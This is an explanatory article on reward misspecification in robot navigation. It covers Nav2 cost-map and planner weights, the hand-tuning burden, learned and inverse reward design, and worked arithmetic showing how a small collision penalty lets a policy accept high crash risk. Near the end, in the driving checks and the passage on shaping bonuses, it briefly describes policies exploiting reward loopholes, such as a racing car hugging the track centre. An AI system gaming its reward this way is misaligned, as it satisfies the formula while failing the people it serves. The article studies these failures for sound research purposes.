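# Reward misspecification in robot navigation: hand-written cost functions and rewards learned from human judgement

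## What is a navigation reward, and when is it misspecified?

A mobile robot, such as one that delivers parcels or guides museum visitors, has to choose its next movement several times a second. Most such robots use a formula to score each movement they are considering, then carry out the one with the best score. Engineers call the formula a *reward function* if higher scores are better and a *cost function* if lower scores are better. An engineer usually writes it by hand, deciding what to measure, such as the distance left to the goal or the closeness of obstacles, and how heavily each measurement should count. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the formula gives a good score to behaviour that its designers would reject.

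### One decision of a delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot is driving along a pavement towards a pedestrian who has stopped to look at her phone. The robot runs Nav2, the open-source navigation software of the Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2), a widely used collection of software for building robots. Nav2 is a typical example. Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020), in *The Marathon 2*, used it to drive two robots a total of 37.4 miles among students on a campus, and *OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a self-driving research vehicle with the same chain of map, route planner and motion controller.

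The robot's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, returns a set of points. Nav2 turns them into a *cost map*, a grid laid over the ground whose squares are usually 5 cm on a side and each hold a whole number from 0 to 255. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, explain the steps. The software follows each laser beam across the grid, marks the square where the beam ended as occupied, and marks the squares that the beam crossed as free. Occupied squares get the value 254 and unknown ones 255, and the planners keep out of both. Around every obstacle the software then spreads a margin of cost that falls off with distance:

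cost = 253 · e^(−k(d − r))

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, r is the radius of the robot's body and k is a number the engineer picks. With k = 3 per metre, a square half a metre beyond the robot's radius has a cost of about 56. With k = 10, its cost is about 2. The pedestrian is the same in both maps, but the robot has little reason to keep away from her in the second. The engineer's choice of k therefore builds a preference into the map before any planning starts.

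A *global planner* next searches the map for a route to the delivery address. One of Nav2's planners penalises each step between neighbouring squares by the step's length times (1 + w · cost/maximum cost), so w = 0 gives the shortest route and a larger w favours staying farther from obstacles, even if the route is longer. The *local planner* then generates many short candidate paths, scores each one, and sends the motors the speed and turning rate for the best one. It starts again a fraction of a second later.

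The scoring is easiest to follow with a specific formula. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, built a system that learns a reward from people's judgements, and for comparison they also wrote one by hand:

R = −(1/5 · goal distance + 1 · heading error + 1/8 · obstacle cost + 1 · change of command)

The formula simulates the path that would follow a candidate action and measures how far from the goal the path ends, how far off the final heading is, how close the path comes to obstacles, and how much the command differs from the previous one. The team chose the weights for these four terms empirically from their recorded data.

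Suppose the goal is 5 m ahead of the delivery robot, the robot moves at 1 m/s, and the planner considers the next second. The table gives the costs of three candidates. The obstacle costs are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Goal distance (m) | Heading error (rad) | Obstacle cost | Change of command | Total cost, obstacle weight 1/8 | Total cost, obstacle weight 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
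| Straight on, brushing past the pedestrian | 4.00 | 0 | 6 | 0 | **1.55** | 2.30 |
| Veer left at the same speed | 4.04 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.73 | **1.86** |
| Slow to half speed | 4.50 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.90 |

With an obstacle weight of 1/8, the robot brushes past the pedestrian. Doubling the weight makes it veer, even though the laser reading, the map and the candidates stay the same.

Many hand-written navigation rewards have the form R = −(w₁·c₁ + … + wₙ·cₙ), where each term c measures something undesirable and each weight w sets how much that term counts relative to the others. The weights are hard to interpret on their own. The example settings in Nav2's *DWB Controller*, the manual page for one of its local planners, give the obstacle term a weight of 0.02 and the path-following terms a weight of 32. The 1,600-fold ratio doesn't measure the relative importance of path-following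 and avoiding collisions, because the terms come in different units and cost-map values run into the hundreds. To predict what the robot will do, an engineer has to calculate the weighted sums or test the robot.

### Reward, return and policy

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward, describes the same robot in more general terms. The *state* s is the situation at a given moment. The *action* a is what the robot does, here a forward speed and a turning rate. (A real robot has only its sensor readings to go by; Seneviratne and colleagues use the current camera image as the state.) A *policy* π is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. After each action the world passes to a new state, and the reward function issues a number R(s, a). The *return* adds these numbers up over the trip:

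G = R(s₀, a₀) + γ·R(s₁, a₁) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 gives later rewards less weight. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

The effect of the discount factor γ is easy to misjudge. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox suggests converting it into seconds. For a vehicle that makes ten decisions a second, γ = 0.9 cuts a reward to a tenth of its value if it lies 2.2 seconds away, and γ = 0.99 does so at 23 seconds. Even at γ = 0.99, a bonus for completing a delivery one minute from now keeps only about 0.25% of its value, so the robot may behave almost as if there were no bonus, even when the reward function includes a large one.

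Motion planning and control theory use the term "cost" where reinforcement learning uses "reward". One is the negative of the other, so minimising cost is the same as maximising reward. A bad formula can spoil the behaviour of either a planner or a learned policy, but the two methods optimise it at different times. A local planner optimises while the robot drives, searching for a good action at every step and usually looking a second or two ahead. Reinforcement learning optimises beforehand, over whole trips, and stores the result in a policy, so the robot need not compute the reward while it drives.

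**The Dynamic Window Approach** (DWA), from *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996), is a classical local planner designed for robots that have to react at speed. It considers only the pairs of forward speed and turning rate that the motors can reach within a short interval. These pairs form the "window". For example, a robot that can accelerate at 2.5 m/s² and decides 20 times a second can change its speed by at most 0.125 m/s before the next decision. DWA then discards every pair whose path would not let the robot stop safely. Each remaining pair, held constant, traces a circular arc, and DWA picks the arc with the highest value of w₁ · progress towards the goal + w₂ · distance to the nearest obstacle on the arc + w₃ · forward speed. In the paper's experiments, the method worked on the robot RHINO among people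 at up to 95 cm/s.

DWB, Nav2's descendant of DWA, has ten scoring terms where DWA had three, and users can write more. With its example settings, DWB tries 20 forward speeds and 20 turning rates and looks 1.7 seconds ahead, or 44 cm at the configured top speed of 0.26 m/s. In March 2024 the Navigation Working Group, where Nav2's developers meet, announced model predictive path integral control (MPPI) as the new default for the standard start-up package. MPPI improves a whole sequence of velocity commands from one step to the next. It still needs a reward, because it ranks its candidates with scoring terms that users can swap and tune.

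**Offline reinforcement learning** learns a policy from recorded data, without further trials on the robot, which suits robots that could injure someone while experimenting. The data is a log of what the robot sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. A log of a person steering a robot contains no rewards, so the engineer computes one for each step afterwards. Different reward formulas can produce quite different policies from the same log. The algorithm estimates the return that would follow each action in each state, then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. If an action is missing from the log, no data corrects an estimate that is too high, and the error spreads because each estimate builds on the estimate for the next state. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids this problem by evaluating only recorded actions during training, while TD3-BC penalises the policy for deviating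 from them.

### A definition of misspecification

Let R be the reward that the engineer wrote, and let R* be the reward that would capture what the designers actually want. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under R, and let π_R be a policy that maximises it. R is misspecified when π_R does badly by the intended standard:

J_R*(π_R) is far below the maximum of J_R*(π) over all policies π.

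The size of the shortfall measures how much the mistake costs.

R can differ from R* and still have the same best policy. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, doesn't change the best policy, but adding a constant to every reward can change it disastrously. Knox gives the example of an agent on a grid that receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. The return is then minus the travel time, so the best policy is the fastest one. Adding 2 to the reward for each step gives the agent +1 for every step before it reaches the goal, so the best policy is never to reach it. Adding a constant is safe only when all possible trips from a given state take the same number of steps, which is seldom true in robot navigation.

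Knox uses a stricter standard. He calls a reward perfectly *aligned* when it ranks outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, in the same order as the human stakeholder does. Suppose a car earns +1 for each stretch of progress and −1 for a crash. A drive that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while staying parked scores 0. This reward is misaligned for anyone who prefers the parked car, even if a completed journey scores highest. Errors in the lower ranks would not matter for a perfect optimiser, but real robots fall short of the optimum, and one that cannot complete the journey reliably has to settle for an outcome further down the list. A reward can also rank sure outcomes correctly but gambles wrongly. Returns of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying put and −50 for crashing put the three outcomes in the right order. Yet a policy that arrives nine times in ten and crashes the tenth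 time averages 4, so it ranks above staying put even if the stakeholder finds that crash risk unacceptable.

Nobody has R* in writing, so the shortfall can't be computed directly. Evidence of misspecification must come from people's judgements of what the robot did, or from stand-ins such as success rates and collision counts. Knox also assumes that people have a consistent ordering of outcomes.

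### Other faults that look the same

If the delivery robot bumps into the pedestrian, the reward may be the cause, but the collision alone does not prove it. In the table above, the reward was the cause, because an obstacle weight of 1/8 made brushing past her the best-scoring choice.

The robot may have misperceived the scene. LiDAR has trouble with glass because much of the laser light passes through it. Seneviratne and colleagues ran DWA with LiDAR ten times in a hallway with glass walls, and it never reached the goal without a collision. A heavier penalty on obstacles would not have helped with walls that were missing from the map.

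The optimiser may instead have failed to find the behaviour that scores best. The same team trained two policies on the same learned reward, one with IQL and the other with TD3-BC. On an outdoor route with pedestrians and a crosswalk, the IQL policy succeeded in eight of ten runs and the TD3-BC policy in one. Ten runs is a small sample, but the reward cannot explain the gap, since both policies had the same one. Local planners can fail in a similar way. DWA scores one short arc at a time, and inside a U-shaped barrier every arc towards the exit can score worse than staying put. In their 2023 survey, Macenski and colleagues describe getting stuck in such local minima as a common weakness of planners that score candidates only on the present moment.

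The last possibility is a wrong model of the robot's motion, which the planner uses to predict where each command will take the robot. Nav2's example settings assume braking at 2.5 m/s², which would stop a robot moving at 1.5 m/s within 45 cm. On wet leaves that allow only 1 m/s², the robot needs 1.1 m, so it can hit someone on a path that the planner had accepted as safe.

An engineer can check whether the reward is at fault by computing it for both what the robot did and what the engineer would have preferred, using the true positions and movements rather than the sensed or predicted ones. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward formula is wrong. If the preferred behaviour scores higher, the fault lies in the sensing, the search or the motion model. Comparisons between complete systems make these causes hard to separate. In the glass hallway, the IQL policy with the learned reward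 succeeded in eight runs out of ten and DWA in none, but the IQL policy also used a camera in place of LiDAR, so the new sensor, reward and optimiser could each have contributed to the difference.

### Two proposed remedies

Knox sketches a procedure for writing better rewards, though he thinks the field has no established best practices yet. Designers choose the simplest set of outcome variables that distinguishes success from failure, combine them in a weighted sum, and adjust the weights until the formula ranks outcomes as they do. His rule of thumb is that the reward should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them.

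The other approach is to learn the reward from people. Researchers collect demonstrations, comparisons, rankings or ratings of robot behaviour and fit a function, often a neural network, to them. HALO does this with yes-or-no answers to questions about what the robot could do in a given camera image.

The two proposals overlap. As Knox points out, an engineer who adjusts weights until they match people's rankings is already fitting a reward to human preferences. When HALO's learned score guides a robot to a goal, it is added, with a weight of 1/5, to hand-written terms for goal distance and heading. The learned score replaces only the obstacle term, which decided whether the delivery robot would brush past the pedestrian.

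## How much work does hand-tuning take?

The obstacle weight that decided whether the delivery robot would brush past the pedestrian is one of many numbers that someone has to choose. Nav2's *Configuration Guide* lists 26 components with adjustable settings, from the cost map to the docking software. According to Automatic Addison's *ROS 2 Navigation Tuning Guide*, an online tutorial, Nav2's settings file has hundreds of parameters. An engineer can leave many of them unchanged. The ones that shape how the robot drives are harder to set because they involve trade-offs, and the right balance depends on the building, the robot and the job.

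### What the engineer sets

Two settings control the margin of cost around obstacles. The *inflation radius* is the distance at which the margin ends, and the *cost scaling factor* is the k in the cost-map formula. Nav2's *Tuning Guide* criticizes the many users who put only a thin margin around walls. It recommends a cost that slopes gently across the whole width of a hall, so that the planner keeps the robot in the middle. It advises increasing both the radius and the "cost scale", which is confusing because a larger k makes the slope steeper.

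One user of a small TurtleBot4 robot lowered k instead, as described in the forum post *TurtleBot4 Navigation Tuning Result*. The user tested each change on six goal positions and settled on raising the radius from 0.35 m to 1.25 m and lowering k from 4 to 1.25. For a robot 20 cm in radius, those changes raise the cost of a square 60 cm from a wall from 0 to about 153. The robot planned its paths farther from walls, and objects at its side disturbed it less often.

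Other settings involve similar bargains:

| Setting | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Margin around obstacles | Thin: shorter routes, closer to walls | Wide: more clearance, but narrow gaps become expensive |
| Shape of the robot | Circle: less computation, but a long, thin robot can't plan through gaps it would fit | True outline: tighter gaps become usable, at the price of more computation |
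| Local planner | Regulated Pure Pursuit: follows the route exactly and doesn't steer around moving obstacles | DWB or MPPI: leaves the route to avoid obstacles, but has more weights to tune |
| Reuse of earlier search results | On: replanning is 40–300% faster | Off: the search takes account of newly blocked corridors |

Nav2's local planner MPPI has separate weights for near-collisions (20 by default) and for a general preference for open space (1.5), plus a penalty of 100,000 for an actual collision. The developers separated the first two so that an engineer can adjust how strongly the robot prefers open space over staying on the route without changing how it treats near-collisions. The maintainers expect MPPI to work fairly well with its defaults. DWB needs more tuning, but they think an engineer can get it to do "nearly any single thing well".

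Hand-tuning is harder when one configuration has to do several things well. In a forum question, *Systematic approach for tuning Nav2 planners and controllers?*, a developer working on a car-like vehicle describes the usual routine of changing the settings file, sending the simulated vehicle to a goal, watching what it does, and repeating. The developer struggled to find one configuration that passed all three tests: a full loop of the environment, a U-turn and a tight corner. Even finding the right setting to change can take work. According to Zheng's *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017), three parameters that determined the quality of the global route in the first version of ROS were missing from the project's website.

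### One weight, two buildings

Sometimes the configuration that an engineer is looking for doesn't exist. Suppose a planner scores each route by

cost = length + w · closeness

where length is in metres, closeness measures how near the route comes to obstacles, and w is the weight to be tuned. In a hospital hall, the robot can drive 10 m past a person, with a closeness of 2, or take a 12 m detour with a closeness of 0. The staff want the detour. The two costs are 10 + 2w and 12, so w must be greater than 1.

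In an office building, the robot can drive 10 m through a doorway, with a closeness of 3, or 12.4 m around it, with a closeness of 0. The doorway is the sensible choice because passing close to a door frame disturbs no one. For the robot to choose it, 10 + 3w must be less than 12.4, so the closeness weight w must be less than 0.8.

| w | Hospital: past the person | Hospital: detour | Office: doorway | Office: detour | Correct choices |
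|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | **11.4** | 12.0 | **12.1** | 12.4 | Office only |
| 0.9 | **11.8** | 12.0 | 12.7 | **12.4** | Neither |
| 1.1 | 12.2 | **12.0** | 13.3 | **12.4** | Hospital only |

Bold marks the route the robot takes. An engineer who starts with w at 0.7 raises it to 1.1 after a complaint from the hospital, but then the office robot starts avoiding doors. At the midpoint, 0.9, both robots take the wrong route.

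The solution is to give people and door frames separate terms. With a weight of 1.5 on closeness to people and 0.5 on closeness to door frames, the route past the person costs 13 and the doorway route costs 11.5, so both robots choose correctly. But the robot now needs software that can tell a person from a door frame, which the basic cost map can't do because it gives every occupied square the same value. The engineer also has to tune two weights instead of one.

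### A separate reward for each environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes the same cycle in robotics generally, where changing the reward to fix a robot's behaviour in one environment breaks it in another. The paper proposes that the designer write a separate reward for each environment and let a program combine them.

The program doesn't simply average the weights. It treats each reward as evidence about a single true reward, on the assumption that the path it produced in its own environment was a good one. If θ stands for a possible set of true weights, then

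P(designed reward | θ, environment) ∝ exp(β · R(path; θ))

where the path is the one the robot takes under the designed reward, R(path; θ) is that path's score under the possible true weights, and β expresses how reliable the program assumes the designer to be. The program multiplies these probabilities across environments to find which weights are most plausible overall, and the robot plans with their mean. A room with no vase in it, for example, provides no evidence about the weight on vases, so the program takes that weight from the rooms that have one.

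Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who used sliders to tune rewards for a robot crossing coloured grids. Another 60 did the same for a robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Each participant designed rewards both one environment at a time and for all environments at once. Working one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average and produced 69.8% less *regret*, the shortfall in true reward, in new environments.

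In follow-up studies on grids, working separately saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Working separately did about as well as joint design when every environment contained all the relevant features, because each small problem was then as complicated as the whole.

The researchers also showed participants the path the robot should take, because measuring regret required a known answer. Working engineers have to decide on that path themselves, so the experiment left out part of the job. The method also would not solve the problem with the two buildings above. It produces one set of weights on the terms the designer supplied, and with a single closeness term, every value of w fails in at least one of the buildings.

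### Trial and error by experts

In reinforcement learning, the reward must also give the algorithm enough to learn from. A reward given only when the robot completes its task may describe the task perfectly and still provide too little guidance, so designers add rewards for partial progress. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also cite a review of reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in which every surveyed publication reported doing the same.

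Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design a reward in one-hour sessions. They called the participants experts, although the requirement was research experience or an in-depth course, and seven were advanced undergraduates. The simulated agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The reward was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

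Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This ranking of the states looks reasonable, but rewards add up over time, so the agent could do best by staying at the water and drinking indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at each step without eating. When choosing rewards, 83% of participants reasoned about how good each state was in itself, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

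The layout also mattered. Twenty-five of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. As with the two buildings, a designer who tested only the easy case could have missed the failures.

The study also found that a reward can suit one learning algorithm and fail with another, a problem the researchers call *overfitting*. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 on the true task with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.

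In a separate experiment, the team trained four algorithms on 107 rewards that the participants had written. One reward scored an average of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. This was the most extreme contrast they found, and extreme results tend to shrink when repeated. The intervals published for 30 further runs imply averages of about 139,000 and 15,000, which is still a large gap. The ranking of rewards under one algorithm also poorly predicted their ranking under another. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the agreement between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. When only the discount factor changed, from 0.99 to 0.8, the agreement between rankings was 0.07 in a larger set of 5,196 rewards.

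An engineer who changes the algorithm may have to tune the reward again, so hand-tuning takes more work than it appears to. Published comparisons are also harder to trust if the designers tuned the shared reward using one of the algorithms being compared. The size of the problem on real robots is uncertain, because the evidence comes from one simple grid and sessions much shorter than a real project.

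### Years of tuning on Crusher

Crusher was a large off-road vehicle that drove itself through vegetation, ditches and boulders. Its designers had to decide, for example, how much dense vegetation it should push through to avoid a small ditch. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) calls hand-written cost functions one of the "black arts" of mobile robotics and reports that they were a large source of frustration early in Crusher's development.

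Hand-tuning was difficult partly because a description of complex terrain often has dozens of features for each patch of ground, and many of them, such as how blue the ground is, have no obvious relation to danger. The team also needed separate cost functions for aerial or satellite data and for the vehicle's own sensors, and the two had to work together. For one site of about 60 km², they trained a classifier to sort the satellite image into types of terrain, then chose a cost for each type by hand. That left fewer numbers to choose, but the classifier also needed tuning, and any change to it could mean revisiting the costs.

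Silver and colleagues argue that hand-tuning is never finished. An engineer may have to adjust the cost function again whenever the vehicle makes a bad decision or encounters new terrain, or when developers change the perception software, as they often do during development. Only people who know both the perception and the planning software can do this work, and there may not be many of them. They also have no way of knowing when to stop. When further adjustments bring little improvement, the cost function may be close to the best available, or the engineers may have run out of patience.

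Measurements of engineering time are hard to find, even for Crusher. The team switched to learning costs from experts' example routes, and by 2007 this was its default way of making maps from overhead data. Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues (2010), in *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, credit machine learning with reducing development and deployment time, and Silver (2010), in *Learning Preference Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots in Complex Domains*, claims "less expert interaction and no hand tuning". Neither summary gives the hours saved, and both come from people who developed the learning methods. Learning also requires experts to provide example routes, and engineers to choose the kind of function to fit and deal with examples that contradict one another. Learning plausibly saved work on Crusher, but the amount is unknown.

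### Letting a computer do the tuning

A computer could search for good parameter values instead of a person. For this purpose, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, developed Adaptive Planner Parameter Learning, a family of methods that keep a classical planner, in this case DWA, and add a learned program that changes its parameters while the robot drives. The program controls eight numbers: the maximum forward and turning speeds, how many samples of each to try, the weights on obstacles, on staying near the route and on reaching the goal, and the inflation radius.

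The methods differ in where they get their guidance. APPLD uses a recording of a person steering the robot. It divides the drive into stretches that seem to need different settings, then searches for parameters that make the planner's commands resemble the person's. APPLI needs only short corrections where the robot does badly. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) designed APPLE for people who don't want to take the controls. It learns from their ratings of the robot as it drives. APPLR trains by reinforcement learning in simulation, without human guidance.

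Xiao and colleagues compared these methods with the manufacturer's default settings on a small wheeled robot, the Jackal, in physical obstacle courses:

| Method | Course | Default settings (s) | Learned settings (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPLD | Demonstration recorded there | 72.8 | 43.2 |
| APPLR | Same course, after training in simulation | 72.8 | 34.4 |
| APPLI | New to the method | 109.2 | 59.0 |
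| APPLE | New to the method | 150.5 | 83.9 |

These gains are large, but the baseline was weak. The default settings capped the robot's speed at 0.5 m/s, while the learned ones allowed up to 2 m/s, so some of the improvement came from raising a limit that an engineer could have changed in a minute. A fairer test of whether the search can replace an expert would compare its settings with those an expert chose for the same course. In 50 simulated environments that APPLR hadn't trained on, the average gain was 14.8%. APPLR was significantly faster in 20 of them, and the default settings were significantly faster in four.

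Automated search replaces some of the engineer's time with computer time. APPLD needed about eight hours on a laptop, APPLI less than an hour per correction, and APPLR about six hours on 500 processors. This could be worthwhile for a company with many buildings to serve.

People still have to give the computer a measure of success. For APPLR, the researchers wrote a reward with three terms: a penalty for each step before the goal, a bonus for progress, and a penalty of 1/d, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Someone must choose a coefficient for each term. The last term treats people and door frames alike, so the problem of the two buildings has moved from the planner's cost to the reward used to tune it.

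APPL can ease that problem by changing the parameters from place to place. It could use w = 1.5 in the hospital and w = 0.5 in the office if its sensor readings distinguish the two. But when a person stands next to a doorway, the same w applies to the person and the doorway.

The researchers compared the methods by traversal time, reasoning that most bad driving (getting stuck, backing up, colliding) makes the trip longer. This measure is sensible on an obstacle course with nobody in it, but in the hospital hall it would reward the wrong behaviour. At a constant speed, the 10 m route past the person is faster than the 12 m detour, so a search for the shortest traversal time would select a w below 0.8. Both robots would then take their 10 m routes, and both trips would count as successes.

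APPLE comes closest to avoiding this, because a person watching the robot can mark the close pass as bad. It learns to predict the rating each set of parameters would receive in the current situation, then picks the set with the highest predicted rating. The prediction is a kind of learned reward, although the experiments still evaluated the resulting behaviour by how long the robot took.

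## How do hand-written navigation rewards fail?

Tuning a reward, by hand or by computer, only adjusts the terms it already has. If the formula has no term for something that matters, no choice of weights will make the robot take it into account.

### A missing term

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains software to recognise them and bases the reward on its output. The robot then comes across lava, which she never thought to penalise, so it drives in if the shortest route crosses it. A delivery robot might do the same with wet concrete.

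Alice's reward worked in the places she had in mind. Like Ratner and colleagues' method, the paper's remedy treats the written reward as evidence of what she wanted, given where she expected the robot to drive. The training environment contains no lava, so every weight on lava fits the evidence equally well, and that weight stays as uncertain as it was at the start.

The robot then needs a way to plan under this uncertainty. Suppose the straight route has six squares, two of them lava, and the detour has ten squares without lava. Each square gives a reward of −1, and the extra reward for a lava square is equally likely to be 5, 0 or −5.

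| Extra reward per lava square | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −5 | −16 | −10 |
| Average | **−6** | −10 |
| Worst case | −16 | **−10** |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case because it then takes the detour around the lava. If it planned with the average weights, as in Ratner and colleagues' method, it would drive through the lava.

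"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the squares in the test maps were lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed about every kind of terrain in training, but the first read lava as grass and the second read it as the target. In the hardest versions, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square.

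The method kept the robot out of the lava more reliably than following the written reward literally, even when the robot had to work from the 50 raw numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. It is hard to separate the effect of that faulty perception from the effect of the missing reward term.

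Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid new things that are harmless or useful, such as a shortcut that opened last week. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar cases. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. If the robot recorded only the colour of the ground, there might be no set of weights that expressed what Alice wanted. The experiments used small grids and rewards that the researchers generated themselves, so they don't show how well the method works with the mistakes that working engineers make.

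### Weights that make collisions cheap

A reward can include all the right terms and still weigh them badly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to move around one another with a simple reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, a different team despite the names, used almost the same one for a robot among pedestrians:

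| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Collision | −0.25 |
| Passing within 20 cm, at distance d in metres | −0.1 + d/2 |
| Reaching the goal | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

The near-miss penalty shrinks from 0.1 at the point of contact to zero at 20 cm. The 2016 paper has a minus sign in front of d/2, which would make the penalty grow to 0.2 as the robot moved away. This is probably a misprint, but an engineer who copied it would reward the robot for moving closer to people it was already too close to.

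The larger problem is the size of the collision penalty. Let p be the chance that the robot reaches its goal without hitting anyone, and suppose that a collision ends the trip. Ignoring time and near misses, going has an expected reward of p − 0.25(1 − p), and staying put has a reward of 0. Going scores higher if

p − 0.25(1 − p) > 0, so 1.25p > 0.25, so p > 0.2

The robot should therefore set off even if it has a 79% chance of hitting someone. The collision penalty would have to be 999 for staying put to score higher whenever the risk exceeds one in a thousand.

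The threshold also depends on the discount factor, which was 0.9 in the 2018 work and applies once per second to a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s. If the goal is 8 m away, the reward for reaching it is worth 0.43 at the start, and the penalty for a collision halfway is 0.16. This raises the threshold from 20% to 28%.

Discounting also penalizes waiting. If the robot could wait five seconds and then cross safely, that plan would be worth 0.25, and crossing immediately would score higher if its chance of success were above about 70%. A robot maximizing this reward would therefore take almost a 30% risk of hitting a pedestrian to save five seconds.

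Even so, a policy trained with these weights can look safe. In one of the 2018 team's simulated tests, their policy reached the goal in all 500 cases. A small penalty is enough when the robot can avoid people without losing much time. It becomes dangerous when every quick route is risky, and a test with enough open space may never produce that situation.

### Eight checks for driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found similar problems in research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. They proposed eight checks for a reward. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning.

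One of the checks concerns *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for behaviour that should help the robot succeed, such as staying near the centre of the lane.

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; of the eight examined closely, none discussed a safety guarantee for it |
| 2. Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
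| 3. Does it accept too much risk? | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
| 4. Can a policy exploit a loophole? | No catastrophic cases, but one racing car stuck to the middle of the track because the reward paid it to |
| 5. Is an important outcome missing? | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| 6. Do two terms measure the same outcome? | No count; penalties for collisions and for repairs would overlap |
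| 7. Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| 8. Does the paper leave out part of the problem description? | Yes, in 9 of 10 papers |

The seventh check matters because tuning by trial and error can overfit the reward to one learning algorithm, as in the food-and-water experiment.

The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, fails the second check. It gives 1 point per metre. By Knox and colleagues' estimate, a car that crashes halfway through a 1 km trip gets 501 points, while a parked car gets none. The crashed car gets 500 points for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane. Total damage to the car subtracts only 0.00002.

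The third check takes more arithmetic. For a car turning at an intersection, Isele and colleagues used a reward of 1 for getting through, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assume that the turn is about 20 m long and takes four seconds:

- A successful turn takes 20 time steps and earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- A crash halfway earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
- Staying put until the 20-second limit earns −1.

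Let p again be the chance of success. Driving and staying put score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, so p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835

At that point, the car completes about five turns for each one that ends in a crash, and it crashes once every 0.11 km. Any safer policy scores better than staying put. Knox and colleagues left out discounting, but adding the paper's factor of 0.99 per step would only raise the distance between crashes to about 0.14 km.

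Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by not driving. The estimate is rough and counts only collisions reported to the police, but that doesn't come close to explaining a factor of 2,000. Nor does the inclusion of one reward written for a racing game, where road safety doesn't apply.

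The crowd-navigation reward passes the second check because it ranks a collision below staying put, and staying put below arriving. It fails the third check badly, since its 20% threshold corresponds to one collision every 6 m on an 8 m trip.

Designers have a reason to keep the collision penalty low. An untrained policy crashes often, so under a realistic penalty it can learn that staying still is best and never get the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers could start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and increase it to its proper value during training. The reward used for the finished policy should reflect how bad a collision really is, however hard that makes early learning.

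They suggest finding that value by putting every term in the same unit, such as money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If completing a delivery were worth $5 and injuring a pedestrian cost $50,000, the robot should stay put whenever the risk of injury exceeded about one in 10,000. This works less well for outcomes without an obvious price, such as frightening someone.

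### Bonuses that a robot can farm

Reward shaping often gives a robot extra reward for getting closer to its goal. *Reciprocal Collision Avoidance for General Nonlinear Agents using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, combines an arrival reward and a collision penalty with a term that rewards approaching the goal. Whether such a term is safe depends on how the reward changes when the robot moves away again.

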